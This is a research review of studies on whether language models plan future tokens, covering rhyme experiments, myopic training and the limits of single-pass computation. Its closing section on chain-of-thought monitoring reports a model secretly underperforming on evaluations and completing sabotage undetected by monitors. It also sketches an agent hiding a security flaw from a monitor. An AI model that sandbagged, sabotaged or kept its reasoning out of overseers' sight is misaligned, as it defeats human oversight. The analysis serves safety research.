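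Ma and Rui did this at every layer, for both the line break and the last word of the first line, with five pairs of prompts and 20 sampled completions per pair. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in early layers but much less well from about layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of completions took the new rhyme. This is probably because the line break copies the rhyme from the last word around layer 30, so a patch to the last word has to come before then to change what is copied.

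In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, but patching the last word worked well. The table shows the percentage of completions that took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced every layer's state at one position.

| Model | Line break replaced | Last word replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 85 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 76 |
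| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 75 |

Gemma-3-12B is a particularly good example of a model carrying information that it doesn't seem to use. Its probe was clearly more accurate at the line break than at the next token, but replacing everything at the line break changed none of 100 rhymes.

As controls, Ma and Rui replaced the state at the last word with zeros or with a state from a sentence about the weather. Both controls produced the new rhyme rarely, if at all. They don't report these controls for the line break, but steering there gave similar results to replacing the state. In Gemma-3-27B, adding the average difference between two rhyme sounds at the line break, between layers 30 and 40, produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions. Steering at the line break had no clear effect in the other two models.

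Five pairs of prompts are enough to distinguish Gemma-3-27B from models near zero, but too few to show how often it relies on the line break. At layer 33, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average was 48% to 78%. The prompts printed in the appendix also include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch couldn't change those. Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their result shows that the line break helps determine the rhyme, but not whether the words before the rhyme changed to fit it.

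### Five heads that carry the rhyme

Ma and Rui also looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the line break attends to the last word. Three heads gave that word 95% to 99% of their attention. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads with their outputs on the other prompt had almost no effect, but replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions.

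Those outputs could contain other differences between the two runs, so Ma and Rui isolated the route from the last word to the line break. They first ran the "fright" prompt with only the state at the last word replaced, and recorded what each head passed to the line break. They then ran the original prompt again, inserting only the recorded outputs of the top five heads. This changed 57% of rhymes, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole state. Patching randomly chosen heads changed none, and neither did patching the multi-layer perceptrons at the line break.

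All five heads are in layers 28 and 30, which fits the depth at which the line break takes over. The exact number of heads is less certain than the route. The effect peaked at five heads on the same five pairs of prompts, then fell to 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen. Other rhymes may use a different set of heads.

### Steering 23 models towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested more models with a larger set of rhymes. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. They steered from one family to another by adding 1.5 times the difference of means to a single token at a single layer. They tried this on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

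Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In most, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The effect was pronounced in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning can't have created it.

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in these models, but steering at the last word is weak evidence for this. If the first line ends in "brick" and steering makes that position resemble "pain", a model that attends to that position only when it has to produce a rhyme will pick up the sound of "pain" and write "rain". The steering changes the sound that the next line must rhyme with, whether or not the model has planned a word to match it. Ma and Rui interpret the same pattern as a sign that a model relies on the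 rhyme word instead of forming a plan at the line break.

The case for planning in most of the models therefore rests on the words before the rhyme. To test these, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what remained. For the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick", the model saw only "And stood for years, enduring every". All the models produced words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. They completed lines written under steering with words from the new family about as often as they completed unsteered lines with words from the original one.

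The steered lines are better evidence than the unsteered ones. Without steering, a first line about darkness could lead to a second line on the same subject, which would suggest "night" even if rhyme played no part. With steering, the first line stays the same, but the second line leads towards the new rhyme. But the test doesn't show how early the preparation starts. A model that wrote "the day and the" just before "night" would pass even if it had chosen every earlier word without preparing for the rhyme.

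In Gemma2 9B, much of the effect on later words passes through two attention heads. Maar and colleagues steered at the line break and compared the scores of two possible continuations, "sun and rain" and "every trick". Without steering, "sun and rain" was 2.6 points behind. With steering, it was 5.48 ahead. When they removed the steering but gave the two heads the outputs they would have had under it, the phrase was 4.61 ahead, so the heads accounted for

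(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the change. The other three couplets they analysed gave 59%, 66% and 93%. The heads attend to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only towards its end. Even a model that responds to steering at the line break may therefore apply much of the rhyme information late.

The line break also seems to encode a rhyme sound more than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night", which rhyme with each other, the probability of the target word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. But in Haiku, separate features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The effect in Gemma3 27B suggests that larger models may represent more specific endings, but this experiment used a single test line and only a few prompts to find the steering direction.

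### How Qwen models find a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoders to trace the features behind each rhyme. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write a second line to complete each couplet. The 14B model produced a full rhyme in about 60% of cases, and the smaller models did so less often.

The larger models showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Partway through, features that normally signal an approaching line ending became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy features for its rhyme sound, which then promoted a rhyming word. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the line-ending features early in the second line, the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon and sometimes wrote several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". With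 these features suppressed, the larger models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they had originally rhymed.

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. In the largest models, about 40% of second lines ended with the new rhyme. This meets the first half of their definition of planning, that a representation causes the later word. The second half is that the representation also produces a context that fits the word. To test this, they removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each one. The model produced the new rhyme equally often for both sets of lines, so the first round of steering had done little to make the earlier words fit the new rhyme.

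There were exceptions over short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the 14B model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in the middle of simple children's stories, larger models more often wrote the word in a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the context.

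Planning was clearer in sentences where one word has to agree with the next. Only the 14B model reliably wrote "an" before words such as "accountant", and suppressing its features for the later word made "an" less likely. Smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still write "there are 1 dog". Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma3 27B with a question about seven keys, four of which were lost. Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. These results show models choosing one word to fit the next, which requires a much shorter plan than a line of verse would.

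### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models | Where intervening changed the rhyme | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | They changed to suit the new ending |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70B | Last word in most; line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32B | Last word in all; line break mainly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | They favoured the new rhyme in all models |
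| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14B | End of the first line, mainly in 8B and 14B | They changed but didn't clearly favour the new rhyme |

The studies largely agree about which models use the line break, so the differences between models seem to be real. Ma and Rui found a strong effect in Gemma3 27B and little or none in Qwen and Llama models, as did Maar and colleagues. The Gemma2 9B result doesn't contradict Ma and Rui's finding that only one model used this position, because they didn't test the Gemma 2 family.

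Size alone can't explain these differences, since Gemma2 9B responds at the line break while Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. Tokenisation doesn't seem to explain them either. Qwen and Llama combine a comma and the following line break into one token, whereas Gemma keeps them separate. But many of Maar and colleagues' first lines don't end in a comma, and the small Gemma-3 models don't show the effect seen in the 27B model, even though they use the same tokeniser.

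Tests of even smaller models fit this pattern. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot line, and it continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met their criteria for planning, and features for "habit" did not affect the output until just before the model wrote the word. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the whole state at the line break in every layer produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

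Jacopin also shows how steering with features can mislead. Features that promoted a chosen word had a strong effect at the line break, but in 703 of 720 samples the model produced the word as the first word of the new line. The rhyme six words later stayed the same. A feature that makes a model output a word immediately doesn't necessarily make it produce that word later. If Jacopin had tested only such features, the failure to change the rhyme would have been weak evidence against a plan. Replacing the whole state avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on finding the right feature.

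The papers disagree about Qwen mainly because their definitions and methods differ. Maar and colleagues treat successful steering at the last word as evidence of forward planning, while Ma and Rui look for a plan that has moved to the line break. To test the words in between, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and turned off steering, so the model could find the rhyme only from hints in the second line. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model towards the new rhyme, which may have pushed it towards the answer so strongly that small hints made no difference. Both results make sense if Qwen models prepare the last few words of a line but don't plan the whole line.

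### What a failed patch leaves open

Probes at the line break were clearly informative in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but patching there changed only 1% or 2% of rhymes. The probe result therefore shows little about what these models use at that position. The patching result shows only that the line break doesn't override an intact rhyme word, so it doesn't rule out a plan.

Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the rhyme word, the line break or both. The model rhymed poorly when they blocked both. With only one blocked, it still rhymed well, but the words before the rhyme set it up less strongly than usual. Either position can therefore supply the rhyme, although this model usually follows the line break when the two conflict.

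The same experiment would help with Qwen and Llama. A researcher could stop the second line from attending to the rhyme word, then patch the line break. If the rhyme changed, the model can use the information at the line break but normally doesn't need it. If the model stopped rhyming, the probe would have found information that the model can't use from that position. A plan could also be spread over several tokens. Ma and Rui replaced single positions within the second line and never got the new rhyme, but they didn't replace several together.

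## Tests of planning that do not depend on a trained probe

Patching and steering can show that a model uses a hidden state, but not why training produced it. Gemma-3-27B might represent a rhyme at the line break because this helps it write the rhyme later, or because the same features help predict the next token. One way to separate these explanations is to change how a model learns and see whether its predictions get worse. Another approach is to estimate how much information early and late hidden states share, without training a probe to predict one from the other.

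### How a later word trains an earlier position

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, the average of −log p for the correct next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but it helps to imagine a separate copy θ_i for each position i. The loss at position j is then ℓ_j(θ_1, …, θ_j), because position j attends to hidden states that the earlier copies computed. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would change the total loss ℓ:

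∇ℓ = Σ_i ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_i + Σ_i Σ_{j>i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The first sum covers how each position's computation affects the prediction at that position, and the second covers how it affects later predictions. If a model gets a rhyme wrong in training, the second sum changes the weights so that the state at the line break would have been more useful for the rhyme. For this reason, *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which studies training as a form of compression, treats all the tokens that follow a hidden state as its output.

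Wu and colleagues trace pre-caching to the second sum, because pre-cached features help only later tokens. Breadcrumbs also help the current token, so the first sum is enough to produce them.

### Myopic training and the myopia gap

Myopic training removes the second sum. Later positions still attend to earlier hidden states, but the training procedure treats those states as fixed numbers, so an error on a later token can't change how the model computes them. Weights θ̃ are myopic if they are the best choice for predicting the next token when all earlier positions also use θ̃:

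θ̃ = argmin_θ Σ_i ℓ_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest loss that myopic weights can reach and the lowest loss that any weights can reach:

myopia gap = min_{myopic θ̃} ℓ(θ̃) − min_θ ℓ(θ)

Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to myopic weights under certain conditions, one of which is that the loss is convex with a single minimum. The losses of neural networks don't meet this condition, so the difference between an ordinary and a myopic training run only estimates the gap.

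A small gap means that a model can do well without pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still pre-cache, giving up some accuracy on current tokens and gaining about as much on later ones. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure a local myopia bonus. They freeze an ordinary model and train a second one that reads the frozen model's states at all earlier positions and only has to predict the next token. The second model's advantage over the ordinary one estimates how much accuracy the ordinary model gives up on current tokens to do better on later ones.

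### A task that requires pre-caching

To check that the method can detect pre-caching, Wu and colleagues invented a task that is very hard without it. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). It has to output

y_n = z_n [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) x_n

The model repeats the current number when the switch is off and must use the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. The sine of the current number never helps compute the current output.

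The transformers had two layers. An efficient solution computes sin(10x_n) in the first layer at every position, then uses attention in the second layer to add up the previous ten values. Myopic training does not reward computing the sines in advance, so the model has to compute all ten from the raw numbers at once in the last layer. The table shows the average error divided by p. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

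| Probability p that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models solved the task, while the myopic ones barely improved on zero. The ordinary model learned to compute a given sine in advance even at p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions will need it.

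Wu and colleagues also used linear probes to find where the ordinary model computes the sines. After the first layer, each state encoded the sine of its own number but not of earlier ones. After the second, it also encoded the sines of earlier numbers. A linear probe can't have computed the sine from the raw input, because the correlation between x and sin(10x) is below 10⁻²⁰ for these random numbers. The first layer might make a sine partly readable by accident, but the myopic models' large errors suggest that such accidents aren't enough to solve the task.

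### The gap on ordinary text

Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million natural-language passages of up to 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Next token only, reading the ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, meaning the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on (geometric) average. Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs are enough for 94% of the benefit. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so the ordinary model apparently loses little. The bonus may be an underestimate, since a different training run might have produced a better second model.

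On text from books, the myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, when there was little earlier text to draw on, but fell behind as the passage went on. We would expect this if the ordinary model uses some of its computation at early tokens to help predict later ones.

An average over all tokens can hide pre-caching that matters only occasionally. If preventing pre-caching raised the loss by 2 on one token in 100, the average would rise by only 0.02. Rhyme words are probably rarer than that in most training data, so a small gap is compatible with planning in verse. The passages are also too short to test for preparation over hundreds of tokens.

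Wu and colleagues then compared ordinary and myopic training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two grew with model size. They conclude that larger models pre-cache more. But all the models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the myopic versions may have kept some pre-cached features, which would make the gap too small. The largest model also trained on batches of 64 passages and the smallest on batches of 512, so with the same amount of data the largest made eight times as many updates, though at a lower learning rate. Its myopic version may have had more opportunity to lose those features, which could explain some of the growth in the gap.

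The gap was much larger for arithmetic. A GPT-2 model with ordinary training multiplied a four-digit number by an eight-digit number correctly 99% of the time, compared with 26% for a myopic model. Adding zeros to the inputs helped ordinary models, which can use the extra positions for calculations, but made myopic models worse. Myopic accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5% when the researchers padded each number to ten digits. Breadcrumbs may therefore be enough for most ordinary text but not for tasks that need intermediate results.

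### Later work on the same question

These 2024 results come from models that are small by current standards. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained even smaller models on children's stories and found a much larger gap. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a difference of 0.76.

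The two studies describe myopic training differently, which may explain part of this. Attention reads earlier states through learned weights called key and value matrices. In Wu and colleagues' version, errors on later tokens still train these matrices, so the model can learn to find useful information in earlier states. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after the matrices, so later errors don't train them to do this. Their myopic models may have done badly partly because they were poor at finding breadcrumbs. Probes for grammar worked about equally well on the ordinary and myopic models, so learning simple grammar apparently doesn't require pre-caching.

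Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature the model learned because it helps at one position also appears at others where it doesn't. For example, a model might represent the sound of an upcoming word at a line break because the same computation helps it choose between "a" and "an" elsewhere.

The researchers measured all three influences in a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, using squares that did not affect which moves were legal next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of the gradient contributed to representing these squares.

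| Source of the training signal | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Next move | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later moves, through this hidden state (pre-caching) | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights (circuit sharing) | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Pre-caching contributed, but circuit sharing probably contributed more. A feature that doesn't help predict the next token therefore may not result from pre-caching. These intervals come from a single trained model.

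Retraining a large model to repeat this analysis would be very expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B. They deleted each of about 14,600 features where it was most active, and divided the effect on later predictions by the effect on the next prediction. A high ratio suggests pre-caching. They then trained linear maps to predict later tokens, much as Pal and colleagues had done, and checked which features the maps relied on. Features with high ratios tended to be less aligned with the maps at every distance up to five tokens.

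Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It suggests that linear look-ahead probes mostly read features that also help predict the next token, which fits the "New York" example, but it is weaker evidence against planning in general. Maps trained on ordinary text learn mainly from common cases, so features that prepare for a rare word would have little influence on them. Many of the features with the highest ratios concerned computer code, such as the definitions of classes and methods, where early decisions can affect text much later.

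In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) changed the transformer architecture. If predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for space in the same hidden state, giving each job its own state should help. They inserted an extra position after every token to predict the next one. Later positions can attend to this extra state for only 64 tokens, while the token's own state remains available. The new design had a lower loss than an ordinary transformer at all five sizes tested, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, and its advantage grew with size from 0.042 to 0.068.

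However, the extra positions also add computation. Monea and colleagues tested a control with the same extra computation but one state for both jobs. The new design beat this control by 0.019 to 0.021 at every model size, which is the gain from separating the jobs. The part of the advantage that grows with size seems to come from the added computation. The experiment is evidence of a small conflict between present and future predictions, but not of one that gets worse as models grow.

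### Mutual information between compressed states

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who presented their study at the ICLR conference in 2026, kept ordinary training and asked how much the hidden states on a prompt have in common with those that produce later tokens. The states for one of their prompts can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, which makes mutual information impractical to estimate directly. They therefore compressed the states first:

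1. Run a trained language model and save the prompt's hidden states from every layer except the last, along with the last-layer state that produces each later token.
2. Train a compressor that replaces each set of states with one entry from a fixed list and tries to reconstruct the originals from that entry. The entry's number is the code. There were 256 possible codes for a prompt and 64 for a later state.
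3. Count how often each prompt code A occurs with each later code B, and calculate

I(A; B) = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The result is zero if the codes are independent. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide it by the largest value in the same experiment, so their curves show how shared information changes with distance, but not its absolute amount.

Small models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small were trained on two artificial tasks. On sequences from an artificial grammar, shared information was highest for the first token after the prompt and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. A model with more than 300 million parameters showed the same rapid decline.

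In the path-finding task, the prompt lists a graph's connections in random order, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. On short paths, which have two intermediate nodes, the prompt shared more information with the state for the second intermediate node than with the state for the first. On long paths, which have four, the shared information stayed comparatively high throughout. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may work backwards from the goal.

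The structure of the graphs could explain the short-path results more simply. Node 2 has only two neighbours, one on each correct path, so looking it up in the list leaves two candidates for the second intermediate node. Looking up node 1 leaves at least four candidates for the first, because node 1 has at least four neighbours. The prompt's states could therefore contain more information about the second intermediate node than about the first without containing a path.

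Each graph also has a second correct path and at least one dead end. The table compares how much information the prompt's codes shared with the correct path the model didn't choose and how much they shared with a dead end.

| Path length | Training | Accuracy | Unused path ÷ dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 92% | 7.60 |
| Short | Several tokens | 88% | 6.29 |
| Long | Next token | 60% | 1.45 |
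| Long | Several tokens | 85% | 1.82 |

All the ratios are above 1, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret as awareness of alternative answers. But the unused path also ends next to node 2 and the dead end doesn't, so a model that marks the goal's neighbours would produce some of this difference.

Multi-token prediction heads had no consistent effect. They slightly slowed the decline on the grammar task. On long paths, they spread the shared information more evenly and were associated with much higher accuracy, but they brought no improvement on short paths.

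On natural text, the researchers asked a different question, namely which earlier states share information with the model's next predictions. The last layers and the most recent 16 tokens shared the most. They also report that most of the information in those 16 tokens comes from the final one, but the formula in their appendix doesn't measure this. Let E be the codes for the first 15 tokens, F the code for the final one and Y the code for the prediction. What E adds to F is

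I(E; Y | F) = I(E, F; Y) − I(F; Y)

The appendix subtracts I(E; Y) instead, which gives the information about Y that F adds to E. The low result therefore doesn't show that the earlier tokens add little.

### Does compression avoid the problems of a probe?

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe their method as free from the confounding that trained probes cause, which is partly right. The compressor for the prompt is trained only to reconstruct the prompt's states, without access to the later tokens, so unlike a large future-token probe, it can't learn to work out those tokens or memorise which words follow which.

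But the compressor is also a trained network, and it learns to keep whatever helps most with reconstruction. For short paths, it had to represent about 591,000 numbers with a single choice among 256 codes, which can carry at most 8 bits, and its reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original states. A plan for one word may change the states only slightly, and the compressor could then easily discard it.

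By the data-processing inequality, the codes can't share more information than the original states, but they can share much less. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that comparisons between distances are still fair because the compressor stays the same. But a single code can preserve information about the next token and lose information about the tenth, so the decline on the grammar task may partly reflect information lost in compression.

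The method was validated on pairs of artificial labels that matched with a known probability. The test was to attach real hidden states to each label, compress the states and check whether the estimated mutual information rose with the probability of a match. The estimate did rise, even when each label stood for 16 unrelated texts. But almost any code that keeps some information about the labels would pass this test, because more frequent matches make the codes more dependent on each other. A harder test would plant a weak signal for the tenth token in the prompt's states and check whether the codes still reveal it.

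One of their arguments against probes is that a probe can perfectly predict a target that is always zero, even though the input contains no information about it. Usable information accounts for this by comparing the probe with a predictor that receives no input. The probe does no better than that predictor, so the usable information is correctly measured as zero.

Surface cues are also a problem. A prompt about football leads to states about football both early and late, so their codes will share information whether or not the model has planned anything. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the text or an untrained network. Mutual information also can't show that the later states depend on the earlier ones, since both may reflect the prompt. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning.

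### What each method could show about a couplet

Suppose a model reads "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and ends the next line with "night". To find out why it might represent the rhyme early, a researcher could train two small models on verse, one of them myopically, and compare their losses on rhyme words alone. If the myopic model did much worse, preparing for the rhyme would probably be one reason ordinary training produces early representations of it. This result might not apply to a deployed model, which has a different size and training history and may have learned another method.

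Mutual information, estimated over thousands of couplets, could show how closely the states at the line break vary with the states that produce the rhymes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that their method gives only average results and can't interpret individual prompts. It could give a high value even if the model had not planned a rhyme for this couplet, or a low value if the compressor discarded the rhyme.

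To learn whether this model used an early representation of "night" in this line, the researcher would still have to change that representation and see whether the ending changed.

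## What a short planning horizon would mean for interpreting a model

Suppose a model's hidden states carry exact information about only the next few tokens, and contain the answer to a hard problem only once the model has nearly finished working it out. The written reasoning would then be part of the computation, and a reader would see steps that the answer depended on. How far this holds depends on how much the model can work out between written tokens.

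### What fits between two tokens

Within one forward pass, information can move to higher layers and later positions, but never to lower layers. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so every chain of dependent steps from the prompt to the next token has to fit within them. A longer prompt lets the model do more calculations in parallel but doesn't allow a longer chain. To feed a result back into the first layer, the model has to write a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues on these grounds that long serial chains of reasoning must pass through the written text.

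In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a formal version of this limit for transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They showed that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass. These circuits have a fixed depth regardless of input length, and their gates can check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1.

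The theorem also limits probes. A linear probe adds only a little depth to the model's computation, so if no TC⁰ circuit can solve a problem, no linear probe at the end of the prompt can read the correct answer on every input. Cycle, the path-finding task from Tele-Lens, is probably such a problem. Its general version is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with very little working memory, and most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits can't solve all of these problems.

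Parity is different, because a TC⁰ circuit can solve it. Let T_j be 1 if the target digit occurs at least j times and 0 otherwise. Then

T_1 − T_2 + T_3 − T_4 + …

is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. The string 838858 contains four 8s, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the count is even. Chiang and Cholak (2022) even built a transformer by hand that solves Parity, in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*.

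Xu and colleagues take Qwen3-32B's near-random direct answers on Parity and Cycle as support for theories about what transformers can express. For Parity, a better explanation is that transformers rarely learn the solution. Changing any one digit can flip the answer, and *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) shows that the weights for such functions are isolated, so small changes to them ruin the result on long inputs.

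Depth may not be the obstacle for Cycle either, at the sizes that Xu and colleagues used. Suppose a model stores a link from each point in the graph to the next point, and in each round extends every link by following the link stored at its end. After r rounds, each link reaches 2^r steps ahead. If the model also records the smallest name along each link, then once the links span the loops, two points are on the same loop exactly when their smallest names match. The longest loops have 100 steps, so seven rounds are enough (2⁷ = 128), and Qwen3-32B has 64 layers. A model that reads from left to right would need extra positions after the list to do this, since earlier positions can't use information from later ones. But Abbe and colleagues, who introduced the task in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), also attribute the main difficulty to learning.

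The theory therefore supports only the claim that every model with a fixed depth needs written steps on problems outside TC⁰ once they are long enough. At ordinary lengths, the limit depends on what the model has learned to do in one pass, and researchers have to measure it.

### How much models solve without writing

Xu and colleagues also tested the smaller Qwen3-8B without written reasoning. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of Qwen3-32B.

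| Task | Chance | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 49.6 | 46.8 |
| Cycle | 50 | 45.4 | 45.4 |
| GSM8K | 20 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| MATH | 20 | 26.9 | 39.3 |
| AIME | 20 | 3.3 | 33.3 |
| MMLU | 25 | 70.6 | 78.8 |

The larger model did much better on the maths problems but no better on Parity or Cycle. The AIME figures come from only 30 problems, so they are imprecise.

The strongest models of late 2026 can do far more without writing any working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a maths problem a model can solve this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with an estimated 6 minutes for the previous best, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests.

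A problem that takes a student 40 minutes doesn't necessarily require a long chain of steps. The student may spend most of that time looking for an idea that the model recognises at once. The result is therefore consistent with the theory, but we can't infer from it whether Astra could find the parity of a long string in one pass. It shows that a problem can be hard for people even if the model can solve it without writing anything down.

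The extra ability probably doesn't come mainly from deeper models. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) provides an algorithm for calculating an upper limit on how many steps in a row a network can compute without producing interpretable text. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure, which closely follows the number of layers across open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. If Astra has a similar design, most of its improvement must come from using its layers better. This fits OpenAI's own research in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which found that models reason better without written steps when their base model is better at predicting text, although some changes in architecture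 help too.

A new architecture could also raise the upper limit. DiffusionGemma writes by repeatedly revising a draft instead of adding one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque serial depth at up to 608,016 operations for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model. This is 28.6 times as many, but the ratio falls to 1.1 if people can interpret what the model passes from one revision to the next. Whether such a model could hide long reasoning therefore depends almost entirely on whether its intermediate drafts mean what they appear to mean.

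### What a monitor can learn from the text

When a model needs its written steps, they are good evidence of how it reached its answer. If Qwen3-32B loses count halfway through a Parity problem, a reader can find the mistake that led to the wrong answer. On an easy question, the model may be able to answer without the steps, so they may only justify an answer that was already available.

Cox and colleagues point out that good training can encourage this mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its answer. If someone inserts a mistake into the reasoning for a question the model can answer without written reasoning, the model may follow the mistake to a wrong answer or ignore it and answer correctly. Users would usually prefer the correct answer, even though the written reasoning doesn't explain it. Tests that insert mistakes should therefore report results for easy and hard questions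 separately.

Developers monitor AI agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical setup, in which a second model reviews an agent's actions and reasoning while the agent works. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. A short planning horizon helps explain why, since an agent that can't work out a complicated scheme in one pass has to write parts of it down.

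A model with a short planning horizon only has to write out the reasoning it can't do internally. Suppose an attacker has instructed a coding agent to leave a security hole while fixing a difficult bug. The agent may need pages of reasoning to find the fix, and those pages may be accurate. But leaving out one safety check could take a single decision that never appears in the text. So the text a monitor reads may not include every reason for the code, even when the reasoning about the bug is long and necessary.

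Recent tests suggest that this gap matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

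That inference is reasonable, but it gives less reassurance as models improve. If Astra can solve a 40-minute competition problem without writing, then some difficult tasks need little written reasoning. Failing to find a hidden code is also weak evidence that there isn't one, because a good code is hard to notice. A more direct test would have another model paraphrase the reasoning halfway through and let Astra continue from the paraphrase. If Astra's accuracy fell, the original wording may have carried information beyond its plain meaning.

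AISI also instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models do this without being told to. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told a monitor was present. Comparing their success rates with and without the warning would help show how much of the missing text they needed.

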